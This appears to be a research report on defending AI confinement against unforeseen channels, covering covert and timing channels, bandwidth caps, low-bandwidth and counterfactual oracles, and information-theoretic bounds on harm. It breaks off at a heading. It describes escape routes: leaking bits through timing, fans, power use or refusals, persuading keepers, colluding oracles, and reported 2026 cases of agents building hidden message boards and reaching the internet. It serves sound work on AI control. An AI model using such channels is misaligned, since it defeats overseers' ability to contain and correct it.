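# Minimal interfaces and bandwidth limits as defenses against unforeseen channels in AI confinement

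## What are unforeseen channels, and how do engineers answer the worry?

AI confinement is the practice of running an AI system inside an enclosure of software, hardware or concrete, so that it can affect the outside world only in ways its keepers have approved. Many writers also call it AI boxing or AI containment. Some keepers want to test a model they do not trust yet, while others hope to get useful answers from a system they may never trust. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) focused on testing. They treated containment as a tool for developing safer systems and agreed with its critics that it is not a long-term solution.

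A channel is any way that activity inside the confined system can change something outside it. Examples include a network cable, a screen with a person in front of it, and the hum of a power supply, if anything outside responds to the hum. Keepers can cut or guard the channels they know about. The worry is that an AI much more capable than its keepers could use unforeseen channels, which the designers did not think of and so did not block.

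### The argument

1. Confinement holds only if the keepers block every channel through which the system could do serious harm.
2. Designers block only the channels they can think of.
3. The more capable an optimizer is (an optimizer being any system that searches for actions that score well on some goal), the larger the space of actions it searches.
4. So some channel probably stays open, and a sufficiently capable optimizer will probably find it.

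The third premise needs the most support. *Strong uncontainability*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, illustrates it with a person from the 10th century trying to guess how people in the 20th will cool their houses. This person might suggest moving somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room, but would not think of an air conditioner. Even an exact blueprint would not help them see how it cools a house, because the design depends on a relation between pressure and temperature that nobody in the 10th century knew. If an AI were as far ahead of its keepers as the 20th century was of the 10th, they could read its escape plan and see nothing wrong with it.

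General superiority may not be necessary. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a system less competent than people overall can still surprise them by searching where they don't look. *The Evolved Radio*, by Bird and Layzell, describes a physical example in which an evolutionary algorithm, a program that keeps and varies the best-scoring candidates, wired up ten transistors through a board of programmable switches. The goal was a steady oscillation at 25 kHz without capacitors, the parts that normally set the frequency. Ten of the twenty runs produced working oscillators. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They picked up radio signals from nearby PCs, using the board's printed tracks as an aerial, and amplified them. Several of the real oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a neighbouring bench.

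The algorithm was not intelligent in the usual sense, and nobody had planned for a radio. But the radio only picked up signals from the laboratory, and nothing got out. The algorithm also received a score for every candidate it tried, whereas a confined AI may get no feedback on a failed escape except a shutdown. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells this case among 26 anecdotes of machine learning systems that surprised their makers, and suggests that the usual constraints become less reliable as optimizers become more capable. The anecdotes were chosen because they are surprising, so they don't show how often such things happen.

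More recent evidence comes from commercial models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in 2026, agents that OpenAI had given no means of talking to one another turned a shared store of software packages into a message board, and built a new one after engineers wiped the first. Gold (2026), in *What went wrong*, reported for CNN that agents also reached the internet through that store, using a flaw that neither OpenAI nor the store's maker knew of. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own test models days later, but that case gives the argument much less support. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) traces it to a misunderstanding with a contractor, which left internet access open by mistake. The models got out through that connection, a well-known kind of channel, and used no unknown flaw. Even in OpenAI's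 case, the store's link to the internet was part of the design, and only the way of abusing it was new. Cutting that link would have stopped this route to the internet without anyone having to discover the flaw.

Searching more options also helps only if one of them works. *Strong uncontainability* notes that no amount of intelligence wins a game of tic-tac-toe against a careful opponent, and that chemists can be confident no reagent turns lead into gold. It contrasts these cases with human psychology, which is complicated, poorly understood and full of past surprises. On this view, the strength of the argument depends on what the AI can interact with. The entry leaves open whether an enclosure could restrict the AI to a set of options "too small and flat to contain interesting options", and whether the best achievable confidence in such an enclosure is more like 20% or 80%.

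(There is a separate argument that containment is impossible in principle. Alfonseca and colleagues, in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, hold that strict containment would require simulating the AI's program, which the limits of computation rule out. That is a problem for a keeper who has to predict what the program will do. A wall works without predicting anything.)

### Lampson's confinement problem

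Engineers had this worry long before they had capable AI. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on his private data. The program might do its job perfectly and also leak the data to the program's owner, and the customer would generally see no sign of the leak. Lampson wanted a way to confine any program, even one written to leak data.

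He then listed ways a program could leak data. One is through the bill for using it. The program's owner has to receive a copy, so the program can hide data in the amount. In an example from a University of North Carolina computer science page, a customer who earns $53,000 owes $100, but the bill comes to $100.53, so the cents reveal the customer's income.

File locks can also leak data. Many systems refuse to let one program write a file while another is reading it. The confined program can therefore signal one bit by opening a file or leaving it closed, and a cooperating program outside can read that bit by trying to open the same file and seeing whether the attempt fails. With three such files, one for the data and two to keep sender and receiver in step, the programs can pass a steady stream of bits.

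In the third leak, which uses no files, the program alternates between heavy computing and other work, and the accomplice watches the whole machine slow down and speed up.

Lampson sorted the channels into three kinds. Storage channels are places the confined program can write to and someone else can read from, and he counted the file lock among them. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to have, such as the bill. Covert channels, such as the load on the machine, were never meant to carry information. In the lecture slides *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, Shmatikov adds the timing channel, which conveys information by when something happens.

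Lampson wrote that confining a program requires enumerating all the channels and blocking each one. He thought their number was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and he doubted that any rigorous method would identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. His own examples covered the full range he could think of. He was stating roughly the first two premises of the argument half a century earlier, about programs with no intelligence.

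Lampson was still fairly optimistic. He proposed letting the customer determine everything the program sends through its legitimate and covert channels. The customer works out the bill from a published price list, and the operating system slows the program down or adds pointless disk activity until its load matches a pattern fixed beforehand. Where this takes too many resources, he proposed accepting some leakage through covert channels but limiting its rate.

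Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, set out to formalize an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem". The AI version is harder than Lampson's in two ways. First, Lampson's leaking program has an owner outside who knows the code and is listening for the signal. A confined AI may have no accomplice, but it may not need one, because it can affect the world through a person who acts on its output or a machine that misbehaves because of it. Second, an AI can look for new leaks as it runs, whereas the programmer of a leaking program has to choose the leak in advance.

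### Bits, capacity, and two kinds of leak

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, such as the result of a fair coin toss. A sender can use n bits to pick out one of 2^n messages, so three bits are enough to specify a dish on a menu of eight, and twenty are enough to specify one person out of about a million.

The capacity of a channel is the most information it can reliably carry, measured here in bits per second. Noise lowers capacity but often doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a program signals once a second by keeping its computer busy or idle, and the watcher misreads a fraction p of the signals at random. The capacity per signal is 1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). If the watcher misreads 11% of the signals, the channel carries about half a bit per second. If he misreads 49%, barely better than guessing, it still carries about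 0.0003 bits per second, or roughly one bit an hour. Lampson made the same point about system load, noting that a suitable code gets the message through however slight the effect, as long as it is not zero.

A covert channel is one that was never meant to carry information but that a sender deliberately uses to do so. For example, a tenant might agree with a friend across the street that a raised blind means "come over." A side channel is a physical or timing trace that reveals information without the sender intending it, as when a burglar can tell from the electricity meter that a family is on holiday. The same physical effect can be either. An eavesdropper who works out what a computer is calculating from its power use exploits a side channel. Babcock and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI could adjust its calculations to draw a message in the power graph, which would be a covert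 channel. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy imagines an AI sending Morse code with the processor's cooling fan.

Covert does not mean unforeseen. Once someone has written about the fan, a designer can bolt it to a fixed speed.

### What a keeper may want to prevent

An AI "getting out" can mean at least three events that a keeper may want to prevent, and these require very different amounts of data.

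The AI might persuade or steer people, sometimes with text alone. A page of 3,000 characters, at 8 bits each, is only 24,000 bits. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, by Bloom and Multicore, describes games in which Eliezer Yudkowsky (five times) and Justin Corwin (26 times) played a boxed AI over text chat. In many of the games, though not all, they persuaded the person playing the guard to release them. Yudkowsky's transcripts are not public, so it is hard to say what worked. An AI can also steer people without tricking them. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an AI that may speak only to one person, Alice, who builds the technology it describes. If Alice carries out steps she doesn't fully understand, the AI is acting through her. Even a single bit can steer the AI's keepers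 if they will act on a yes or no.

The AI might take over outside computers. This can require even less data than a page of prose if a machine at the other end has a suitable vulnerability. The Slammer worm, which spread across the internet in January 2003, was 376 bytes long, or about 3,000 bits.

The AI might also copy out its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has them can run a copy beyond the keepers' reach. A model with a trillion weights stored at 16 bits each occupies 16 trillion bits, or two terabytes. Over a line that carries a million bits per second, sending the weights takes about 185 days, while sending the persuasive page takes a fortieth of a second. A limit that makes stealing the weights impractical may therefore do nothing to prevent persuasion, so anyone who calls a box "secure" needs to say which of the three it is secure against.

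### Four replies, and two ways for a barrier to work

Engineers answer the worry with four measures. They can give the AI a minimal interface, an output path as narrow and simple as the task allows. In the extreme case, the AI is an oracle, which is allowed to act only by answering questions, and it replies with a few bits. They can run the AI on hardware and software that have passed formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. They can isolate it physically, starting with an air gap, which means no network connection to the outside. They can also stack several independent barriers, in the hope that no single flaw opens all of them. Babcock and colleagues recommended stacking because every major sandboxing product they examined had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years.

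How much these measures help against unforeseen channels depends on how each barrier works. Some barriers block items on a list. A firewall rule closes a particular port, a patch removes a particular bug, and bolting the fan stops signals sent through the fan. The argument applies fully to these barriers, because the list includes only what its author thought of.

Other barriers limit the total amount of information that can leave. Suppose the only path out of an enclosure is a wire, and a simple device on the wire passes exactly ten bits at fixed times and then cuts the connection. The outside world receives one of 1,024 possible messages, even if the AI has corrupted every program in the enclosure by methods nobody has thought of. This is an exception to the second premise, because the designers have limited attacks they did not foresee.

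A bandwidth limit holds only if all information leaves through the limited channel. The device on the wire can't stop a radio signal from the circuit board or a technician who walks out with a disk. It must also fix the timing of signals, since one pulse sent in any of 1,024 possible seconds carries ten bits through its timing alone. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to limit the covert channels, which doesn't solve the problem of unforeseen ones because he had to know which channels existed. The wire's designers also need a list, but theirs covers exits from the enclosure. It is shorter than a list of attacks and easier to check, at least if there are no physical exits that physicists haven't discovered.

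By this test, an air gap alone belongs with the lists, because it removes network connections but does not block sound or radio. A formal proof falls somewhere in between, because it covers attacks nobody has imagined, but only on the machine as the specification describes it.

In *Information theoretic boxing of superintelligences*, Mckernon and Shovelain propose applying the same idea in the other direction, by limiting what the AI knows about its surroundings. If an escape requires I_X bits of information about the outside and the AI has I_T bits, it cannot escape while I_T is less than I_X, however intelligent it is. But I_X is hard to estimate for a real building, and a model trained on a large part of the internet starts with a very large I_T.

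They also discuss the objection that a few bits may be worth far more than their number suggests, as when a short password unlocks a very long message. This applies to outputs as much as to inputs. They reply that the password is valuable only to someone who can go on to read the message, and a keeper who limits information limits that step too. For outputs, the cap must therefore also cover whatever the first bits set in motion. If 3,000 permitted bits contain a program that opens a new outside connection, the device on the wire still counts correctly, but it doesn't count the traffic on the new connection.

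## How much harm can a few bits of output do?

Suppose the device on the wire works perfectly, so that nothing leaves the enclosure except a short answer at a fixed time. The possible harm then depends on how many answers the AI could choose from and how people would react to each.

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analysed various ways of controlling an oracle, an AI restricted to answering questions. It concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. The slides for *The AGI Containment Problem* make the stronger claim that if the keepers ask only a small number of multiple-choice questions, the few bits of output leave no room to hide messages or tricks. A few bits certainly leave little room for a message, but a trick may need fewer bits than a message does.

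### The low-bandwidth oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) starts from a deliberately pessimistic model. A person asks a question, and the oracle picks one output from a set containing o₁, o₂ and so on, plus a special output, e. The ordinary outputs end the episode, the period over which the oracle collects reward for one question. The output e eventually leads to the oracle's release. The oracle gets the highest possible reward for escaping and strictly less for anything else, and it is arbitrarily intelligent, so it finds e and chooses it.

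The model doesn't specify the content of e, which could be a bribe, a threat, or a blueprint with a hidden flaw. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that such an answer exists, without claiming to know that it does, because a design that is safe in the worst case should also be safe in milder ones.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle can't choose e because it has to pick from a list L of permitted answers, and the keepers leave out any that might lead to escape. In the extreme case L contains only "yes" and "no", and Armstrong and O'Rourke think it highly unlikely that either word would get the oracle released. If the keepers want free-text answers, they could estimate K, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and permit only messages shorter than K.

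Nobody knows K, and it is not a fixed number. It depends on who or what receives the message, and on the question.

The keepers also need a way to reward good answers. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's main example, L is a list of companies and the question is which company's stock will do best over the next week. The keepers read the answer, act on it, wait a week, and then pay the oracle

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

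where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the rank of the chosen stock. The best stock earns a reward of 1 and the worst earns 0. With 32 companies, which makes a 5-bit answer, the third-best stock earns 29/31, or about 0.94.

The episode then ends, which is essential because the oracle must care only about the reward for its next answer, not about the state of the world many questions later. Otherwise it might give a series of individually harmless answers that together lead to its release. For example, an oracle that cared about next year might name a mediocre company this week because that company, once rich, would be likely to buy the oracle and connect it to the internet. An oracle that cares only about this week's R would lose reward by naming that company.

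### A bound that holds for any level of intelligence

The oracle is safe if every answer on the list is safe, but its keepers will rarely be sure of that. The following bound, which is this report's own and not Armstrong and O'Rourke's, limits what an AI can do with the list when they are unsure.

Imagine that the keepers secretly replace the AI's answer with n random bits, so that each of the 2^n possible answers is equally likely. The people outside don't know about the switch and treat the answer as the AI's. Let q be the chance that serious harm follows. Then, if the answer is the AI's only influence on the outside world,

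P(harm) ≤ 2^n × q.

To see why, consider one possible state of the world, including everything the AI might know about it. Each of the 2^n possible answers has some chance of causing harm if people receive it. A random answer's chance of causing harm is the average of these chances. The chance for the answer the AI picks can't be larger than the sum of them all, which is 2^n times the average. Since this is true in every state of the world, it is also true on average over all of them, however much the AI knows about which state it is in. The bound doesn't depend on how the AI chooses, so a more intelligent AI can't get around it.

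With a random-answer risk of one in a million, the bound comes out as follows.

| Length of answer | Possible answers | Chance of harm is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 | 2 in a million |
| 5 bits | 32 | 32 in a million |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | about 0.1% |
| 19 bits | 524,288 | about 52% |
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | no bound |
| a page of text (24,000 bits) | 2^24,000 | no bound |

A random page is almost always gibberish, so its risk is far below the assumed one in a million, but even a realistic figure gives a useless bound if just one possible page would reliably talk its reader into opening the box. There are 2^24,000 possible pages, a number with more than 7,000 digits. A random page has one chance in 2^24,000 of being the dangerous one, and multiplying that chance by the number of possible pages gives a bound of roughly 100%.

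For short answers, an AI can reach the bound exactly. Suppose a thief has one try at a safe with 2^20 possible combinations, about a million, and a confined AI knows the right one. Ten random bits don't help the thief, so his chance is one in 2^20. If the AI instead sends him the first ten bits of the combination, he has to guess only the other ten, and his chance is one in 2^10, or 1,024. The AI has multiplied the risk by 2^10, the most the bound allows.

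The n in the bound has to count the possible answers, not the average information per answer. Suppose an oracle replies "no" 999 times out of 1,000 and sends a full page the other time. It sends only about 24 bits per question on average, but the page still gets out. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) makes a similar point about leaks of secrets. Shannon's standard measure of information is an average that suits a channel used many times. A better measure for an adversary who sees only one output is how much that output raises his chance of guessing the secret.

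### Where would "one in a million" come from?

The keeper has to estimate q, because the bound doesn't provide it. If one of 1,024 permitted answers is certain to cause a disaster, then q is at least 1/1,024 and the bound is useless. So a keeper who estimates q at one in a million for a 10-bit answer is already claiming that no permitted answer is more than about 0.1% likely to do harm.

Measuring q directly is impractical, because to be 95% confident that it is below one in a million, people would have to act on about three million random answers without a disaster. The keepers have to estimate q instead by thinking about what people will do with each answer.

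The same difficulty arises in AI safety with a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the better-scoring part of some trusted set of actions instead of picking the best action. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is very likely to be safe even if nobody has inspected the apples. But it also asks where the trusted set comes from and how anyone would estimate the error in it. It warns that making the quantilizer more selective will seem to improve performance while raising the risk, until it fails, possibly suddenly. Lengthening an answer has a similar effect, because for a fixed q, each extra bit makes the answer more precise and doubles the bound.

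The size of q also depends on what is at stake. Suppose the keepers ask "Should we connect you to the internet?" and will follow the answer. If the answer is random, they will connect the AI half the time. If connecting it would be a catastrophe, q is 50%, and limiting the answer to one bit gives no protection.

Yudkowsky gives a less obvious example in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue in which Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions and Bob keeps finding problems. Alice eventually retreats to an oracle that outputs just a few bits at controlled times, and proposes asking it which of two policies would better get the world through the dangers of AI. Bob replies that the answer could steer the future toward a hostile AI. The keepers wouldn't notice anything wrong, since they presumably asked only about policies that looked reasonable.

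Alice then proposes that the AI write proofs of theorems chosen in advance. A verifier checks each proof, outputs 0 or 1, and is then destroyed with thermite. Bob admits that this might work but then calls it useless. The proposal is safer than the policy question partly because the AI can't produce a 1 at will. It can always get a 0 by submitting a bad proof, but if the verifier has no bugs, it can get a 1 only by submitting a valid proof.

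This suggests that keepers should ask a question only if they would be willing to act on any of the permitted answers, even one picked at random.

### Long answers with little choice

An AI may be able to output more than a few bits while still having little choice over what it outputs. *How to safely use an optimizer*, a forum post, describes asking a powerful AI that may secretly be pursuing its own goal for something long, such as a design for a machine. The keepers have a test that any acceptable design must pass. Before asking, they also use a hash function (which scrambles its input into a number) to set a random rule that excludes all but one in m of the possible designs. The AI has to find a design that satisfies both the test and the rule.

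Suppose a trillion designs would pass the test, of which a thousand are dangerous, and the keepers set m to a billion. About a thousand acceptable designs survive, so the AI can probably still find one, but the chance that any dangerous design survives is at most one in a million. The 2^n bound gives almost the same figure, because choosing among a thousand survivors takes about 10 bits and a random acceptable design has a one-in-a-billion chance of being dangerous. The design itself can be thousands of bits long, because n depends on how many designs the AI could have picked.

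All this assumes that dangerous designs are rare among the acceptable ones. In a comment on *How to safely use an optimizer*, Gwern argued that they are often common, because computer systems are normally insecure. In his scenario, an oracle produces a plan for curing cancer that calls for a database. MongoDB and PostgreSQL would both do the job, but MongoDB is easier to leave open to strangers by mistake. The oracle uses its one bit of freedom to pick MongoDB. The keepers forget to set a password, and the oracle's weights soon spread across the internet.

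Another commenter replied that picking the database means choosing one particularly important bit, which is more freedom than the method allows. If two random plans survive, the AI can only choose between those two. This is a fair point, but reducing the AI's influence doesn't make the method safe here. If half of all acceptable plans use the unsafe database, a random plan is unsafe 50% of the time, which is already intolerable, and an AI choosing between two random plans can find an unsafe one 75% of the time. The post's reply was that keepers should use the method only for goals where most acceptable answers are safe, and should keep the oracle's own computer off the internet and away from the plan. Isolating the computer this way is easy and would have stopped this particular leak.

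### Many answers

Even one-bit answers add up over many questions. Suppose an oracle can say only "yes" or "no" but has a goal that reaches far beyond the current question. It answers honestly for months, until people trust it, and then starts to slant its answers so that they lead people, step by step, to carry out its plan. Any plan that a computer can store is a string of zeros and ones, so in principle enough yes/no answers can convey it.

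A careless or malicious user might ask an oracle for its plan one bit at a time, starting with "Is the first bit of your plan a 1?", and write down the answers. After about 3,000 such questions, he would have a program the size of the Slammer worm. Answers can also add up in ordinary work. Suppose engineers ask which of two designs is better, build on the answer, and ask again about the next part. After twenty such questions, the oracle has picked one design out of about a million, even though the engineers wrote all of it.

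Under the bound, twenty yes/no answers count as a single 20-bit answer. If a random series of twenty answers would have a one-in-a-million chance of doing harm, the bound no longer limits the risk, because there are just over a million possible series.

The keepers are better off if the questions are unrelated. Suppose that, whatever the earlier answers were, a random 5-bit answer to the next question would add at most a one-in-a-million risk. A deliberately chosen answer would then add at most 32 times that, and a thousand questions would give a total risk of at most 3.2%. This condition is hard to meet, because earlier answers can make later ones more dangerous. If the thief already has fifteen of the twenty bits of his combination, five random bits will open the safe with a chance of 1 in 32. Trust can have a similar effect, since after a year of good advice people may stake far more on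 the next answer than they did on the first.

Armstrong and O'Rourke answer the long-run argument with episodic reward. An oracle whose only goal is the reward for the current question has no reason to use its answer to further a plan that would benefit it next year. This is a good reply if the oracle does have only that goal, whereas the cap on bits holds whatever the AI's goals are. If training has left the AI with some lasting goal, rewarding it at the end of each episode doesn't remove that goal, and the keepers are left with the bound for all the answers together.

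Using several oracles doesn't avoid the problem either. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine keepers who are confident that any 5-bit message is safe but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each half is safe on its own, but the two may be dangerous together. (Bleach and ammonia are each reasonable suggestions for cleaning a sink, but mixing them produces toxic gas.) If the keepers can check and reward the first half before they run the second oracle, the first oracle has nothing to gain from what the second will do. If they can only judge the two halves together, each oracle can deliver half of a dangerous message, and both collect the reward for escaping.

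The two oracles may not need to communicate to do this. Both know the question, and if only one of the 1,024 messages is dangerous, both can identify it. If many are dangerous, each has to guess which one the other will choose, which is easy for two copies of the same model and perhaps hard for two very different ones. In a set of slides, Armstrong lists "no acausal trade" among the conditions for a safe oracle, meaning no deals between agents that never communicate but can predict what the other will do. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) instead assumes that sufficiently different AIs with no contact can't keep up a coordinated deception, and so has isolated superintelligences check one another's work. There isn't much evidence either way for systems that capable, but it seems unwise to rely on this assumption when the oracles come from the same developer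 and learned from the same data.

Finally, an oracle can convey information by declining to answer, which gives a yes/no question a third possible outcome. In the hash-function scheme, an oracle can try to get its keepers to relax the rule by pretending it found no design, until a dangerous design gets through. Even if they never relax it, the oracle conveys one bit per request by choosing whether to respond. A commenter on *How to safely use an optimizer* wondered whether an AI could conquer the world in "one awkwardly delivered kilobyte", which would take about 8,000 requests at that rate. Keepers could scrap any oracle that keeps refusing, but that wouldn't help if its successors refused for the same reasons.

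### Predictions that make themselves true

An oracle's prediction can affect the outcome it predicts within a single episode. When a famous oracle names a stock, investors buy it and the price goes up. The oracle then has an incentive to name whichever stock will rise most *once it has been named*. Episodic reward doesn't remove this incentive, because the price rises before the episode ends.

In a toy model by Armstrong and O'Rourke, an oracle publicly predicts a company's profit, and the actual profit becomes 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. If the company would have earned 6, a prediction of 6 raises its profit to 7.8. An oracle rewarded for accuracy would do better to predict 10.5, because the profit would then be exactly 10.5 (70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5).

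*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) adds that an oracle with a lot of freedom in phrasing its answer may choose a phrasing that makes the answer come true. A fixed list of answers removes that freedom, but the oracle can still choose which item to name. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose outcome doesn't depend on the answer, such as which of 32 asteroids will pass closest to Earth this year. They also allow "top answer preserving" questions, where announcing the answer may change the outcome but doesn't change which answer is best. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

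Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, avoids the problem by rewarding the oracle only on rare occasions when nobody sees its answer and an automatic system scores it. The oracle therefore predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction. Its answers can be any length, but its safety depends on the AI pursuing only that reward, whereas a short list of answers also restricts an AI with other goals.

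Self-fulfilling predictions don't break the 2^n bound. If investors would rush to buy any stock the oracle named, they would also rush to buy one named at random, so q already includes the damage. Such predictions are less useful, though, because the keepers wanted to know which company was doing well and instead learned which one the oracle could promote.

### Limiting what goes in

Keepers can also limit what the AI knows. The thief's accomplice is dangerous only because it knows the combination. If it knew nothing about the safe, the thief's chance of guessing the combination would still be one in 2^20, no matter how much the accomplice sent him.

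A second bound, derived in the same way as the first, covers this case. Suppose the AI receives at most k bits about the state of the world, and any message chosen without that information has at most a probability p of doing harm. The AI can then respond to what it learns in at most 2^k ways, so P(harm) is at most 2^k × p, however long its messages are. An AI that learned three bits of the combination could raise the thief's chance to at most 8 in 2^20.

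Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, apply the same step to a problem in statistics. Researchers who analyze one dataset repeatedly, choosing each new analysis in light of the last, often reach findings that hold only for that dataset. Dwork and colleagues show that if all the earlier results together fit into k bits, and an analysis chosen in advance would mislead with probability β, then the next analysis misleads with probability at most 2^k × β. Here too the bits add up across steps, since k covers all the earlier results.

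The input bound helps when harm requires specific facts, such as a password, a software version, or the name of a guard's daughter. It does not help if some fixed message would work on almost anyone. If a single page could persuade most readers to let an AI out of most boxes, p would be large before the AI had learned anything about the people guarding it.

Control theory has a more general result about information and influence. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, consider a controller acting on a system whose state is uncertain, and measure the uncertainty by its entropy, in bits. They prove that

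ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

The left side is how much a controller that observes the system can reduce the system's entropy. ΔH_open is the most a controller could reduce it without observing, and I(X;C) is the number of bits the controller gains by observing. Each bit of observation therefore allows at most one extra bit of reduction.

Suppose a lamp in a closed room is equally likely to be on or off, and a person outside has a button that switches it from one to the other. If he can't see the lamp, it remains equally likely to be on or off whether or not he presses the button. If he gets one bit, "on" or "off", he can make sure the lamp is off. But if the button turns the lamp off whatever its state, he doesn't need to see anything. The ΔH_open term covers this kind of control, and a limit on input does nothing to reduce it, just as denying someone information about a lock doesn't stop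 him from blowing up the door.

Touchette and Lloyd point out that reducing entropy is necessary for control but not sufficient. Harm may not require reducing entropy at all. Steering people toward one particular outcome reduces uncertainty, but setting fire to a laboratory increases it. So the theorem limits how precisely an ignorant AI can steer, but we can infer much less from it about how much damage the AI can do.

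It is also unclear how far the theorem applies to an AI that learns as it goes. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, left controllers that use memory, learning and adaptation to future work. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) fills part of this gap by describing information-theoretic limits that hold for any controller that doesn't see the future, including one based on deep learning. But those limits are on how well a controller can suppress disturbances, and nobody has turned them into a limit on escape.

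In practice, k is hard to keep small because every question adds a little to what the AI already knows from training. A request to rank 32 drug candidates reveals what the laboratory is working on, and the next question may reveal what people did with the last answer. Resetting the AI after each question removes what it learned from earlier questions, but not what it learned in training.

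## What can get out alongside the intended answer?

The bounds on harm hold only if n counts everything that leaves the enclosure, and other information usually leaves with a short answer. The answer's timing and spelling can carry information, and the surrounding system produces receipts, error messages and logs. People who call an interface narrow may mean that it has low capacity, that it has few paths (routes from inside to outside, such as the reply, the error log or the time of sending), or that whatever receives the message is simple, like a lamp that is either on or off.

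An interface can do well on one of these and badly on another. A doorbell is a single path to a very simple receiver, but a visitor who has agreed on a code with someone inside can use it to send a whole novel. An email system that accepts one tiny attachment a day has a low capacity, but the program that opens the attachment may have millions of lines of code.

### Timing, spelling and silence

Suppose an oracle may answer only "yes" or "no" but can choose which second of a minute to answer in. The word carries one bit, and the timing carries up to log₂(60) (about 5.9) more. Someone outside with a watch can therefore receive any of 120 messages instead of two. If the oracle can also withhold its answer, the number rises to 121. If the risk from a random message is one in a million, the 2^n bound rises from 2 in a million to 121 in a million.

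The count also depends on how precisely the receiver measures time. A program that records arrivals to the nearest millisecond can distinguish 60,000 arrival times in a minute, so timing alone carries about 15.9 bits and the bound rises to 12%. Even with no accomplice listening, a person may interpret a slow "yes" as a doubtful one and act differently.

The way an answer is typed can carry a little more information. If each letter can be uppercase or lowercase, there are eight ways to write "yes" and four ways to write "no". Trailing spaces would allow more variants.

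A small device on the output path can remove all of these choices. It accepts one bit from the AI, waits until the minute is up, and then prints "yes" or "no" itself, padded to the same length. If no bit has arrived by then, it prints "no", so the outside world again receives one of two messages. The device has to be separate from the AI's computer, because programs that share a processor can affect one another's speed.

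The fixed release time makes every question take as long as the slowest one. If most answers are ready within a second, the keepers get one answer a minute instead of sixty. They could compromise by releasing answers only at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 seconds. An answer that needs more than a second would then take at most twice as long as necessary, and timing would carry log₂(7), or about 2.8, bits instead of 5.9. Fixing the length of answers has smaller drawbacks, though short answers waste space and long ones don't fit.

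A less obvious drawback of the default answer is that it hides failures. If the AI crashes or refuses to answer, the keepers see the same "no" they would see if it had answered honestly. To check for this, they can occasionally ask a question whose answer they know to be "yes". They should also choose as the default whichever answer leads them to do less. But if an engineer opens the AI's error log to find out what went wrong, the log becomes another output channel, usually a high-bandwidth one.

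### Grading leaks by speed

Designers of military computers faced the same problem when one machine held both secret and unclassified data. In 1985 the US Defense Department published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for judging such machines. One chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, graded leaks by how many bits per second they could carry. The table adds how long a leak at each rate would take to send a program the size of the Slammer worm, a page of text, or the weights of a trillion-parameter model.

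| Rate | Orange Book grade | Worm (3,000 bits) | Page (24,000 bits) | Weights (16 trillion bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | "high" above this rate | 30 seconds | 4 minutes | 5,000 years |
| 1 bit per second | acceptable below this rate in most settings | 50 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes | 500,000 years |
| 1 bit per 10 seconds | system should be able to log use above this rate | 8 hours 20 minutes | 2.8 days | 5 million years |

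The guideline sets a threshold at 100 bits per second because many terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and it seemed odd to call a system secure if it leaked as fast as an ordinary device printed. It tolerates leaks below one bit per second because they were part of the machines' basic design and expensive to remove. These grades suit someone guarding large files. A leak graded "acceptable" would take half a million years to carry the weights, but less than a working day to carry a persuasive page.

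### Why not just remove the leaks?

*Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) argues that practical high-security systems can never completely eliminate covert channels, because the leaks come from features that people need. Its example is a payroll system with a public part, which holds the hours each employee worked, and a secret part, which calculates the pay. Each week the public part signals the secret part to read the hours, waits for confirmation that it has finished, and then resets the hours to zero. The secret part can leak information by delaying the confirmation.

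Other researchers had proposed a filter that replies to the public part immediately, whatever the secret part does. This closes the leak, but the public part no longer gets confirmation that its request arrived, and it may erase the hours before the secret part has read them. The system can keep old copies of the hours, but only until it runs out of storage.

Another remedy is to add noise. In some secure databases, a change goes through only if every user with a copy agrees, and the user who proposed it learns only whether it passed. A user who knows a secret can signal 1 by vetoing and 0 by agreeing. The system can obscure the signal by adding random vetoes. By Moskowitz and Kang's formulas, if 15 users each veto 10% of the time, the leak falls from one bit per vote to about 0.15 bits, but an honest change needs almost five attempts on average. At 20%, the leak falls to 0.03 bits and an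 honest change needs 28 attempts.

### The Naval Research Laboratory's pump

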